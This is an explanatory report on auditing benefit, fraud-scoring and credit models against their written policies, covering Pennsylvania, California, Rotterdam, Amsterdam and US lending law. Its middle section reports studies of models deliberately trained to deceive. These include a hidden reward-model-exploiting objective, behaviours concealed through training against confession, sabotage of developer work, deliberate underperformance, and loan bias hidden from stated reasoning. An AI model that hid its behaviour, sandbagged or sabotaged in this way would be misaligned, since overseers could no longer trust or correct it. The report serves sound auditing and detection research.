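The share of test cases that a divergence affects depends on how the auditor generated them. To estimate its real effect, the auditor can multiply three numbers:

expected harm per year = real claims in the group × share decided wrongly × harm per wrong decision.

Suppose an audit of the hospital-visit benefit confirms two divergences, and the model gets every claim in both groups wrong:

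| Divergence | Share of test cases | Real claims a year | Error per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays men aged 60–64 | 2.5% | 4,000 | £300 overpaid | £1,200,000 |
| Refuses spouses of out-patients over 100 miles away | 10% | 50 | £1,500 withheld | £75,000 |

The second divergence is four times as common in the test, but the first costs 16 times as much. An agency might still reasonably start by fixing the second, because it leaves 50 people unable to afford to visit a spouse in hospital, while the overpayments harm no claimant unless the agency demands the money back. The auditor should report the number of people, the amount of money and the direction of the error separately, since combining them into one score requires a judgement about whose losses matter more.

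Past caseloads also leave out people who never applied, and the divergence itself may be why they didn't. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (2024) describes a test of a website that tells households which benefits they might qualify for. The website rated every test household ineligible for subsidised child care, though at least 4.6% were potentially eligible. A disagreement rate as low as 4.6% can therefore include every household that the benefit could have helped. Families who believed the website would not have applied, so the agency's records would contain no wrongly refused claims for an auditor to count.

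## How often auditors find a divergence that was planted

When an audit of a real system finds nothing wrong, the system may comply with its policy or the auditor may have missed something, and often nobody learns which. Researchers can measure how reliable an audit method is only on models whose true rule they already know. In most such trials, they build a departure from policy into a model, give the model to auditors without revealing the departure, and count how often the auditors find it.

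### How a trial works

A well-designed trial has five steps:

1. Train or instruct a model to depart from its normal rule in a chosen way, such as ignoring the distance to the hospital.
2. Check on test cases that the departure took hold.
3. Prepare comparison models without the departure.
4. Give the auditors all the models and a method, but not the answer.
5. Count the hits (altered models in which the auditors find the departure) and the false alarms (unaltered models in which they report one).

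The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. If a share *p* of deployed models diverge from their policies, and a method has hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

share of reported divergences that are real = *ph* ÷ (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If one model in ten diverges, and the method flags 80% of those but also 20% of compliant models, then only 31% of the models it flags diverge.

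How often auditors find a divergence depends just as much on their task. An auditor checking a suspected divergence has a yes-or-no question to answer, such as whether the model ignores distance, and a coin flip is right half the time. If the auditor instead has to search for any departure from the policy, a random guess will almost never name the right one.

Planting a divergence can also show whether to trust an audit that finds none. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found differences close to zero between demographic groups in the decisions of five language models. The same audit measured a planted disparity of 0.5 standard deviations as 0.48, so it would probably have caught a real one of that size.

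### LIME and SHAP on the hospital-visit benefit

In 2021, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* whether LIME and SHAP could reveal the faults in networks trained on the hospital-visit benefit. Both methods estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision. The faults had arisen in ordinary training and were not planted, but the researchers knew the policy and had already measured the faults with dedicated test sets. They ran SHAP on 500 ordinary claims, ranked the facts by their average effect, and found no contradictions with SHAP in the 120 LIME explanations they checked.

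SHAP revealed the fault in the networks trained on 2,400 ordinary claims. Sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most influential inputs, and distance had no more influence than the irrelevant inputs. In the networks trained on 50,000 ordinary claims, distance and patient type ranked high, and only sex still ranked low. These networks looked sound under SHAP, although the dedicated sets had shown that they wrongly granted most claims that failed only on age or only on distance. They used distance, as SHAP indicated, but not in the way the policy requires.

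The low rank for sex isn't evidence of a breach, because the policy makes sex decisive only for people aged 60 to 64. A compliant network would also give it little influence, so an auditor who treated the low rank as a breach would raise false alarms about compliant networks. Steging and colleagues also had an advantage over most auditors, since they knew which 12 of the 64 inputs should matter.

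### Auditors with and without a warning

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared confirmation and discovery directly. They trained image models on three tasks, including estimating bone age from hand X-rays and recognising dog breeds. To make faulty models, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then tested each model by adding the signal to images it had placed in other classes. A model counted as faulty if it reclassified more than 85% of these images into the signal's class, and as normal if it reclassified fewer than 10% for every signal.

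The most common type of explanation was a heat map, which marks the pixels that most influenced a decision. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to the map a faulty model should produce, which marks only the signal. They counted 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. For bone-age models tested with the hospital tag, heat maps from faulty models scored 0.65 to 0.81, but those from normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that a normal model was faulty.

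A second method, concept activation, measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the model's decision. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. It produced no false alarms on normal models. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, as an auditor who didn't suspect a planted fault would, faulty and normal models gave similar results.

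Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible false signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
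|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Those who had concept activation without the warning were undecided about it. The warning also made people with concept activation less willing to recommend the normal model.

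*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more favourably that some explanation methods may detect signals nobody suspected. However, studies of this kind compare explanations from faulty and normal models, while the auditor of a deployed system usually has only one model.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. Anthropic's model learned to exploit flaws in this scoring and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

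Human teams can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic repeated it with AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives results for this game and for two other tasks with planted behaviours:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Build a test that separates models with and without a specified behaviour | 88% of runs |
| Find unspecified behaviours, with a human reviewing the transcripts | 7 of 10 behaviours |
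| Find the hidden objective in a single run | 13% of runs |
| Find the hidden objective by pooling many runs | 42% |

The agent's success rate therefore falls from 88% to 13%, or 42% with pooling, when it doesn't know what to look for. The change of task explains only part of this drop, because the models also differed and the hidden objective was especially hard to find. The 13% and 42% may also overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had used the same game to develop it.

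Tools for examining the model's internals and a search engine for its training data were key to winning. Searching the training data might help just as much with a benefits model, if the agency lets the auditor read the case records the model learned from.

The experiment in which GPT-4o learned to report its own weights had already shown that training can improve a model's self-reports. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on meant to make a new model describe what it had learned. They tested it on an open copy of the auditing-game model, which has 52 behaviours that serve its objective. Over 100 questions, the copy described 16 of the behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it, but it never stated the objective. For an audit against a written policy, the 16 behaviours could be enough,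 because a pattern of wrong decisions is a divergence whether or not anybody knows the reason.

### AuditBench

A single hidden objective is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or opposing AI regulation. They trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B with each behaviour, 56 models in all. They trained half on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of that training.

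The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent could always question the model through ordinary chat, and in most runs it also had one additional tool. The table shows some of the results. Each row covers 16 runs per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
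|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with automated prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write a user's messages, with automated prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with automated prompts | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The improvement came from the automation, which used a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. But an ordinary chat interface doesn't let the user continue raw text or generate the user's side of the conversation, so 35.5% may be the more realistic figure for an outside auditor of a commercial model.

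Access to a model's internals helped less than better prompting. It helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five tools that used internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations, success stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Such tools can lower success partly because models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then pursued those faults.

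Access to model internals did help a great deal with some behaviours. In one set of models, the agent with chat alone found the opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. But forcing the first words of the answer, with automated prompts, revealed the opposition in 15 runs without access to internals.

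The add-on built by Shenoy and colleagues, which requires access to the model's weights, found the behaviour in 59% of runs. In their comparison, the next-best tool scored 53% and the best tool for reading internals scored 44%. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for raw text, so the add-on may be only slightly ahead of the best prompting tool.

### Confirming a behaviour that prompts don't reveal

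The agents in AuditBench often had evidence of a planted behaviour but didn't think of the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder's output pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is hard to think of the right hypothesis, even though checking one against evidence is easy.

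Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed a method for an auditor who already has the hypothesis. The auditor trains the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but lets only 3–25% of the trainable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily. The score is

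*R* = (behaviour after limited training) ÷ (behaviour after unrestricted training).

The researchers first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks drew out the behaviour no more often than in control models that lacked it, but limited training separated all five models from their controls. So an auditor who suspects the right behaviour can still fail to confirm it by prompting if it depends on a circumstance the auditor doesn't reproduce. A benefits model that ignored the capital limit only in claims marked for automatic payment would pose the same problem.

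Kane and colleagues also tried the method on seven AuditBench models, and it distinguished each of them from the original model. Comparing this 7 out of 7 with the 58% for discovery would exaggerate the gap, because these models were smaller than those in the main AuditBench results and the researchers had selected ones that showed their behaviour clearly.

### Counting false alarms

AuditBench counts a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones as a complete success, but an auditor who sent an agency a list of ten breaches, nine of them imaginary, would do considerable harm. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes such errors in open-ended audits of models with a planted preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. In roughly 25% of sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted.

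This makes it risky to run an audit many times and report anything that turns up once. If each session had an independent 25% chance of producing the nuclear-energy finding, ten sessions would have a 94% chance of producing it at least once. *Distill to Detect* instead counts how many sessions reach the same conclusion. But a false finding can also recur, as the nuclear-energy finding did across both kinds of model, so the auditor should also run the sessions on a model without the planted preference.

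Shenoy and colleagues measured false alarms for one kind of claim. They attached their add-on to two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. The models reported this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't have it. One such report roughly doubles the odds that the model underperforms on purpose, which would raise an auditor's estimate from 10% to about 19%.

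In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) counted both hits and false alarms in one blind trial. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two versions without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The auditor got all five right, but the agent's reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost in summaries of thousands of conversations.

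This is closer to confirming a suspicion than discovering a problem, because the auditor knew to look for sabotage and the models made little effort to hide it. The trial was also too small to rule out frequent false alarms. Even an auditor that wrongly flagged 78% of innocent models would clear two out of two about 5% of the time.

The trial most like a lending audit is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). The researchers instructed a language model to let a hidden factor, such as the applicant's gender, influence its loan approvals and to leave that factor out of its written reasoning. An automated procedure identified the factor and the direction of its effect in 34 of 40 cases. It also correctly excluded all 40 biases that the model stated openly, but this doesn't measure how often it would raise false alarms on unbiased models. The instruction called for a "very strong" hidden criterion,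 so weaker biases would probably be harder to find.

### Are planted divergences easier to find?

Planting a behaviour can leave traces in a model that ordinary training doesn't. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 models before and after each was altered, using random text unrelated to the planted behaviour. Given these differences, an AI agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even though it could ask ten times as many questions.

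Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to training data in which every example shares a theme. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few traces or none. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed in as much unrelated text as planted material. The comparison also requires a copy of the model from before the change, which the auditor of a deployed system may not have.

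The way a behaviour is planted can also make it much harder to read, even when models show it equally often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it at similar rates. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time with the most realistic method, which blended the habit into the model's original training data. The models were very small, and a different tool read one of the blended habits more easily. Still, the results suggest that trials with standard planted behaviours overstate how well tools for reading a model's internals would work on ordinary faults.

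*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that an altered model should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce natural text and activations. According to its survey of earlier work, the auditing game study reported only how often the behaviour appeared.

Other features of these trials make planted behaviours harder to find. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess to their behaviours, whereas a model that learned the wrong pension age from old records hasn't been trained to hide it. At least one method also works on behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. After training that changed 5% of the trainable numbers, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search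 had ever found the model doing. Part of the difference may come from safety training, which probably makes those two behaviours harder to learn.

An audited party can also shape the evidence it supplies, so success rates from trials with full cooperation may be too optimistic.

For methods that look only at decisions, the complexity of a divergence matters more than its origin. The right test claim reveals a wrong pension age whether a researcher planted the error or the model learned it from bad data. But researchers tend to plant divergences that can be stated in one sentence, such as favouring male applicants. Ordinary training can produce messier ones, such as the misuse of distance that SHAP missed in the networks trained on 50,000 claims. None of these trials compares planted and ordinary divergences on the same decision task, so nobody can yet convert a hit rate for planted divergences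 into one for a deployed benefits or lending model.

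## Public benefits: eligibility decisions and fraud scores

Benefit law often sets exact limits on income, age and family size, so an auditor can work out a reference decision for most claims. But agencies also use models to rank claimants by how likely they are to have broken the rules, and use the rankings to choose whom to investigate. The law rarely requires an agency to investigate a particular person, so almost every selection is discretionary and has no reference decision.

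A fraud score usually comes with only a stated purpose, such as finding incorrect claims, and a list of factors that the law forbids. An auditor can test the score against both. The score diverges from the policy if changing only a forbidden factor changes whom it selects, or if it fails at its purpose, for instance if the people it selects have broken the rules no more often than people chosen at random.

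### Pennsylvania's screening website

Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website tells people whether each of five benefits is worth applying for. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, audited it with 68,983 test households, and it rated all of them ineligible for subsidised child care. They built the households from census data, estimated missing facts such as total assets from other surveys, and used a script to enter each household on the website. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science turned hundreds of pages of statutes and manuals into code, which produced the decisions used to check the website's answers.

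| Benefit | Households eligible according to the website | Households eligible under the coded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Child care | 0 | 3,198–4,641 |
| School meals | 4,230 | 3,310 |
| SNAP (food assistance) | 21,071 | 21,568–26,945 |

The ranges come from facts that the website doesn't collect. SNAP, for example, allows some households to deduct medical costs and child support from their income, but the website has no questions about these. Escher and Banovic therefore wrote one version of the rules that was too strict and one that was too generous. Both versions accepted every household that the website accepted, so the website wrongly turned away at least 497 households and at most 5,874. (The paper's discussion also mentions wealthy households that the website wrongly accepted for SNAP, which contradicts this result.)

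Researchers used a counterfactual pair to trace one cause of the website's errors. Two parents earned $39,000 between them, their 16-year-old son earned $5,000, and the limit for a family of four was $41,200. SNAP rules exclude a schoolchild's earnings, but the website rated the family ineligible. When a researcher changed the son's income to zero, the website rated the family eligible.

The totals for school meals hide errors in both directions. The website accepted 939 households that did not qualify under the coded rules, including a family of five with an income of $828,500, against a limit of $55,815. It also missed 16 families that qualified only through a foster child, because the form has no question about foster children.

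Women who ask about cash assistance have to state whether they have had an operation that prevents pregnancy, an intrusive question that nothing in the cash-assistance manual makes relevant. In the same audit, Escher and Banovic resubmitted 9,074 households with the answer changed. Every result stayed the same, so the question doesn't cause a divergence.

The coded rules are the weak point because they depend on one researcher's reading, and the official texts weren't fully reliable either. The cash-assistance manual still described a programme that the state had abolished on 1 August 2019, so anyone who coded rules from the manual alone would have reported false breaches.

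### Checking the stated reasons in California

When a California county denies or stops food assistance, it must send the claimant a notice stating the legal basis. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tested whether a solver could check these explanations for CalFresh, the state's version of SNAP. They took 50 cases from a public register of appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, assets and student status. The language model o1 translated the state's manual into logical rules, each linked to its source paragraph, and then put the county's explanation into the same form. The solver checked whether the rules, facts, explanation and decision were logically consistent with one another.

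In one case, San Diego County stopped a claimant's benefits because a monthly income of $2,678.41 exceeded the limit for one person. The solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation the same, the solver reported a conflict with the paragraph on gross income. They created all the failing cases by reversing the decision.

The reported accuracy was 97.7% overall, with 90% for student status and 100% for each of the other four categories. The solver was much less precise in identifying the responsible paragraph, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. According to the paper, the solver consistently listed the right paragraph, so the low scores mean that it also listed wrong ones. At 0.51, about two in three of the listed paragraphs would be wrong.

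The 97.7% probably overstates how well the system would find real faults. Few agencies would send a notice as obviously contradictory as one that approves a claim because the claimant earns too much. A more likely fault is a notice that overlooks an exception, which the solver can catch only if o1's translation of the rules includes that exception. The rule printed in the paper makes anyone above the gross income limit ineligible, but the appeal decision in the same case lists exceptions, including one for households with an elderly or disabled member. If the solver had only the printed rule, it would accept a notice that wrongly refused a disabled claimant for exceeding the limit.

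The method checks only the explanations given for decisions. An explanation can be consistent even if the county's system decided for a different reason, so these results can't show which rule the system actually applies.

### Which conditions language models get wrong

Language models handle simple conditions well when they have the text of the law, but in the tests reported in *Confidently Wrong* they had trouble with nested exceptions. Sometimes a model identified that an applicant failed the main requirement but didn't properly check the exemptions. In the first round of tests in March 2026, all the errors were refusals of eligible applicants.

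When a new prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, wrongful refusals fell from seven to four of the 68 spacecraft cases, but 20 wrongful approvals appeared, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. By April, the model no longer made most of the original errors, even without the new prompt, so these results are more useful for choosing test cases than for judging current models.

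Models also confuse related provisions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested legal research tools on US unemployment insurance law, including whether each state may deduct SNAP debts from unemployment payments. The tools' 20 reasoning errors on that question followed a few patterns, such as treating a law on child support deductions, or on recovering overpaid unemployment benefit, as permission to collect SNAP debts. On another question, some answers from a tool called STARA looked wrong only because the US Department of Labor report used as the answer key had missed genuine provisions that STARA found.

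Results are worse on the full range of questions that claimants ask. Vals AI's 2026 SNAP benchmark, since archived, measured average pass rates of 57.5% for applications and interviews, 60.0% for questions before applying and 61.4% for renewals. Vals AI concluded that the models weren't accurate enough to trust at any stage. The questions cover practical advice as well as eligibility, so not every failure is a misapplied condition.

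A wrong answer can also mean that the model doesn't know this year's limits. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* measures how well models calculate taxes and benefits from memory, so its scores don't separate missing knowledge from misapplied rules. An auditor should give the model the same documents it has when deployed, then vary one condition at a time. *benefits as code* provides 199 test cases for six US programmes, including SNAP and Medicaid. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) uses one eligible and one ineligible person for each benefit, so a model can't score well by always answering yes.

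### Rotterdam's fraud score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED analyzed the model and published their findings in March 2023. They had the trained model, the code that built it and its training data. The model combined 500 small decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, Dutch language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

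The journalists first compared real groups in the training data, such as men and women. They then made two copies of the data, one in which everybody was a man and one in which everybody was a woman, and scored both. This turns every person in the data into a counterfactual pair. If gender has no effect of its own, then

P(selected | woman, other facts) = P(selected | man, same other facts).

They treated the top tenth of scores as selected, as the city's own code did.

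| Factor | Real groups | Copies that differ only in this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Over-represented among those selected by a factor of 1.7 | By a factor of 1.09 (one child) |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be selected | More than 1.5 times as likely |

Both comparisons are necessary. Most of the gap for parents came from other facts that go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Other facts hid about half of the effect of being a woman. Overall, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be selected.

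Several inputs measured knowledge of Dutch, and changing them all from good to poor made selection 2.22 times as likely. Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Financial problems also raised the score. When the journalists combined factors, the model selected a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man. Some of the invented people were implausible, such as people over 60 with a young child, so the model's response to them may not matter in practice.

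The effects of gender and language are the strongest evidence that the model diverged from the written rules. Dutch equal-treatment law forbids discrimination by gender and race, and the Netherlands Institute of Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. The test shows that the model used these factors, but it doesn't settle whether that was illegal, because Dutch authorities have wide powers to profile people when they investigate welfare fraud.

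The score also did little to identify people who had broken a rule. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. About 21% of randomly chosen recipients had broken a rule, often unintentionally, so a 50% improvement would mean that about 32% of those selected by the model had done so. The city would have investigated the other two thirds even though they had broken no rule. One expert reviewer called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems slightly too harsh if the city's figure is right.

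The training data helps explain the model's weak performance. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model was trained on very little data about the group it scored most harshly. Rotterdam, which had suspended the model in 2021, accepted the overall findings.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The two-copy test would find no effect of nationality, because nationality is not an input. Yet in the city's first test on real applications, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Other inputs can stand in for a forbidden factor, and detecting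 this requires data on outcomes.

The city also wrote down a fairness rule, which gave auditors something definite to check. The share of people wrongly flagged had to be equal across groups. Lighthouse Reports compared this with other possible rules, using the original model's results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's rule) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
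| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The figures imply that investigators considered 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating. When these rates differ, reducing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another, so an auditor who can choose the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find a violation. Both percentages may be biased, since the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

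The city then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the test data. In 2023 it tried the new model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The gap between women and men could be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of all applicants, it would fall just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

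The model more clearly failed at its main purpose, which was to reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that were justified. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model flagged more applicants than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, according to the city's own analysis.

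An auditor who relied on the official description would have missed all this. The *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What access made each audit possible

| Audit | What the auditors had | What they couldn't test |
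|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | A public website, published rules and census data | The code, and rules that depend on facts the form doesn't collect |
| California | A published manual and appeal decisions | The counties' decision systems, and notices that nobody appealed |
| Rotterdam | The model, its code and training data without outcomes | Whether the model was wrong more often about some groups |
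| Amsterdam | Versions of the model, its code and error counts by group | Individual cases |

Pennsylvania refused to release its source code, but anyone could enter a household on the website without certifying that it was real. Fraud scores can't be tested this way because claimants never see them. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years on requests to Rotterdam, which disclosed more than any other agency it approached at the time. The city withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each input instead, but it accidentally included the underlying records in the same file. A Pulitzer Center guide to such requests rates training data as very hard to obtain, models and source code as hard, and lists of inputs as medium.

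Amsterdam kept the individual records, ran tests that Lighthouse Reports had designed, and returned only the totals, a compromise that other agencies could copy. This protected privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

For fraud scores, the most valuable records are the outcomes of investigations into randomly chosen people, because other outcomes depend on whom the agency already suspected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how the United States collects such records for SNAP. State auditors re-examine a random sample of cases every month, and the federal government publishes the type and cause of each error they find. Many states already use predictive models to choose which SNAP cases to double-check, and auditors could test these models on the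 published records. However, the public files leave out households found to be ineligible, so auditors can't use them to test how well a model identifies those households.

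## Consumer credit: lending policy, stated reasons and forbidden factors

A credit model in the United States has to satisfy three texts at once: the lender's own policy, the law that forbids certain factors, and the duty to give refused applicants specific reasons. Each text needs its own test:

- The lending policy sets conditions, such as a maximum ratio of debt payments to income. It often gives a reference decision, so an auditor can count breaches case by case. Language models can help, as in the Erste Bank study that checked applications against the bank's lending principles.
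- The law on forbidden factors rarely settles whether a particular applicant must get a loan. It mainly limits how decisions may differ between applicants, so the natural test is a counterfactual pair that differs only in the forbidden factor.
- The duty to give reasons applies to the refusal notice. The auditor compares the reasons in the notice with the rule the model actually applied.

Suppose a lender's policy is to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and its model refuses an applicant because theirs are 45%. If the notice to the applicant gives a short credit history as the reason, the decision follows the policy but the notice is false.

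### Forbidden factors in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as amended in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or who have exercised certain consumer rights. For decades Regulation B, which implements the Act, covered two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a forbidden factor. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without a legitimate business justification.

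In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which it writes under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB argues in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act has no wording about the effects of a lender's actions, unlike the housing and employment laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to consider effects. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act and two more have assumed they are possible, but the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

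*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026 and says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

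Neutral factors are still illegal under the new text if they work as proxies that somebody designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a group. And the change doesn't touch the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and under which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015. The same audit finding can therefore have different legal consequences for a mortgage and a credit card:

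| Finding | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as the CFPB now reads it | Fair Housing Act (mortgages) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only the applicant's race changes the decision | Breach | Breach |
| The lender chose a neutral factor in order to exclude a group | Breach | Breach |
| A neutral factor excludes more of one group, without that intention | No breach | Breach if the lender has no legitimate justification |

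States add their own rules. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it would push lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). An auditor has to determine which of these texts apply before calling anything in the last row of the table a divergence.

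Age needs a separate test because it is the only forbidden factor that a statistically sound scoring system may use. Under Regulation B, the system must treat the age of elderly applicants, defined as those 62 or older, at least as favourably as that of the most favoured younger group. An auditor can check this by varying only the age and plotting the score. From 62 upwards, the score must never fall below its highest value at younger ages. Systems that don't meet the statistical criteria may consider age only to assess a relevant element of creditworthiness. This stricter rule would presumably apply to a language model that nobody has validated on the lender's own loans.

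### What makes a stated reason true

When a US lender refuses an application, it must give the applicant the principal reasons or explain how to get them. The forum post *Reg B Adverse Action* quotes the regulation, which requires the reasons to be specific. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

The reasons must also be the ones the lender actually used. Lenders often tick reasons on a sample form, but under the official commentary (in a copy CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026), ticking the closest item isn't enough. For example, a lender that accepts references from banks but not from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". To write the notice correctly, the lender has to know in some detail the rule it applies in practice.

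In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars on how this duty applies to complex algorithms and to the sample forms. It withdrew both in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*; Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules*, 2025). According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency's earlier position was that lenders can't excuse a violation by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The withdrawal removed this explanation but not the duty, and the April 2026 rule leaves the section on refusal reasons unchanged, so a lender that can't explain its model still has to give specific reasons.

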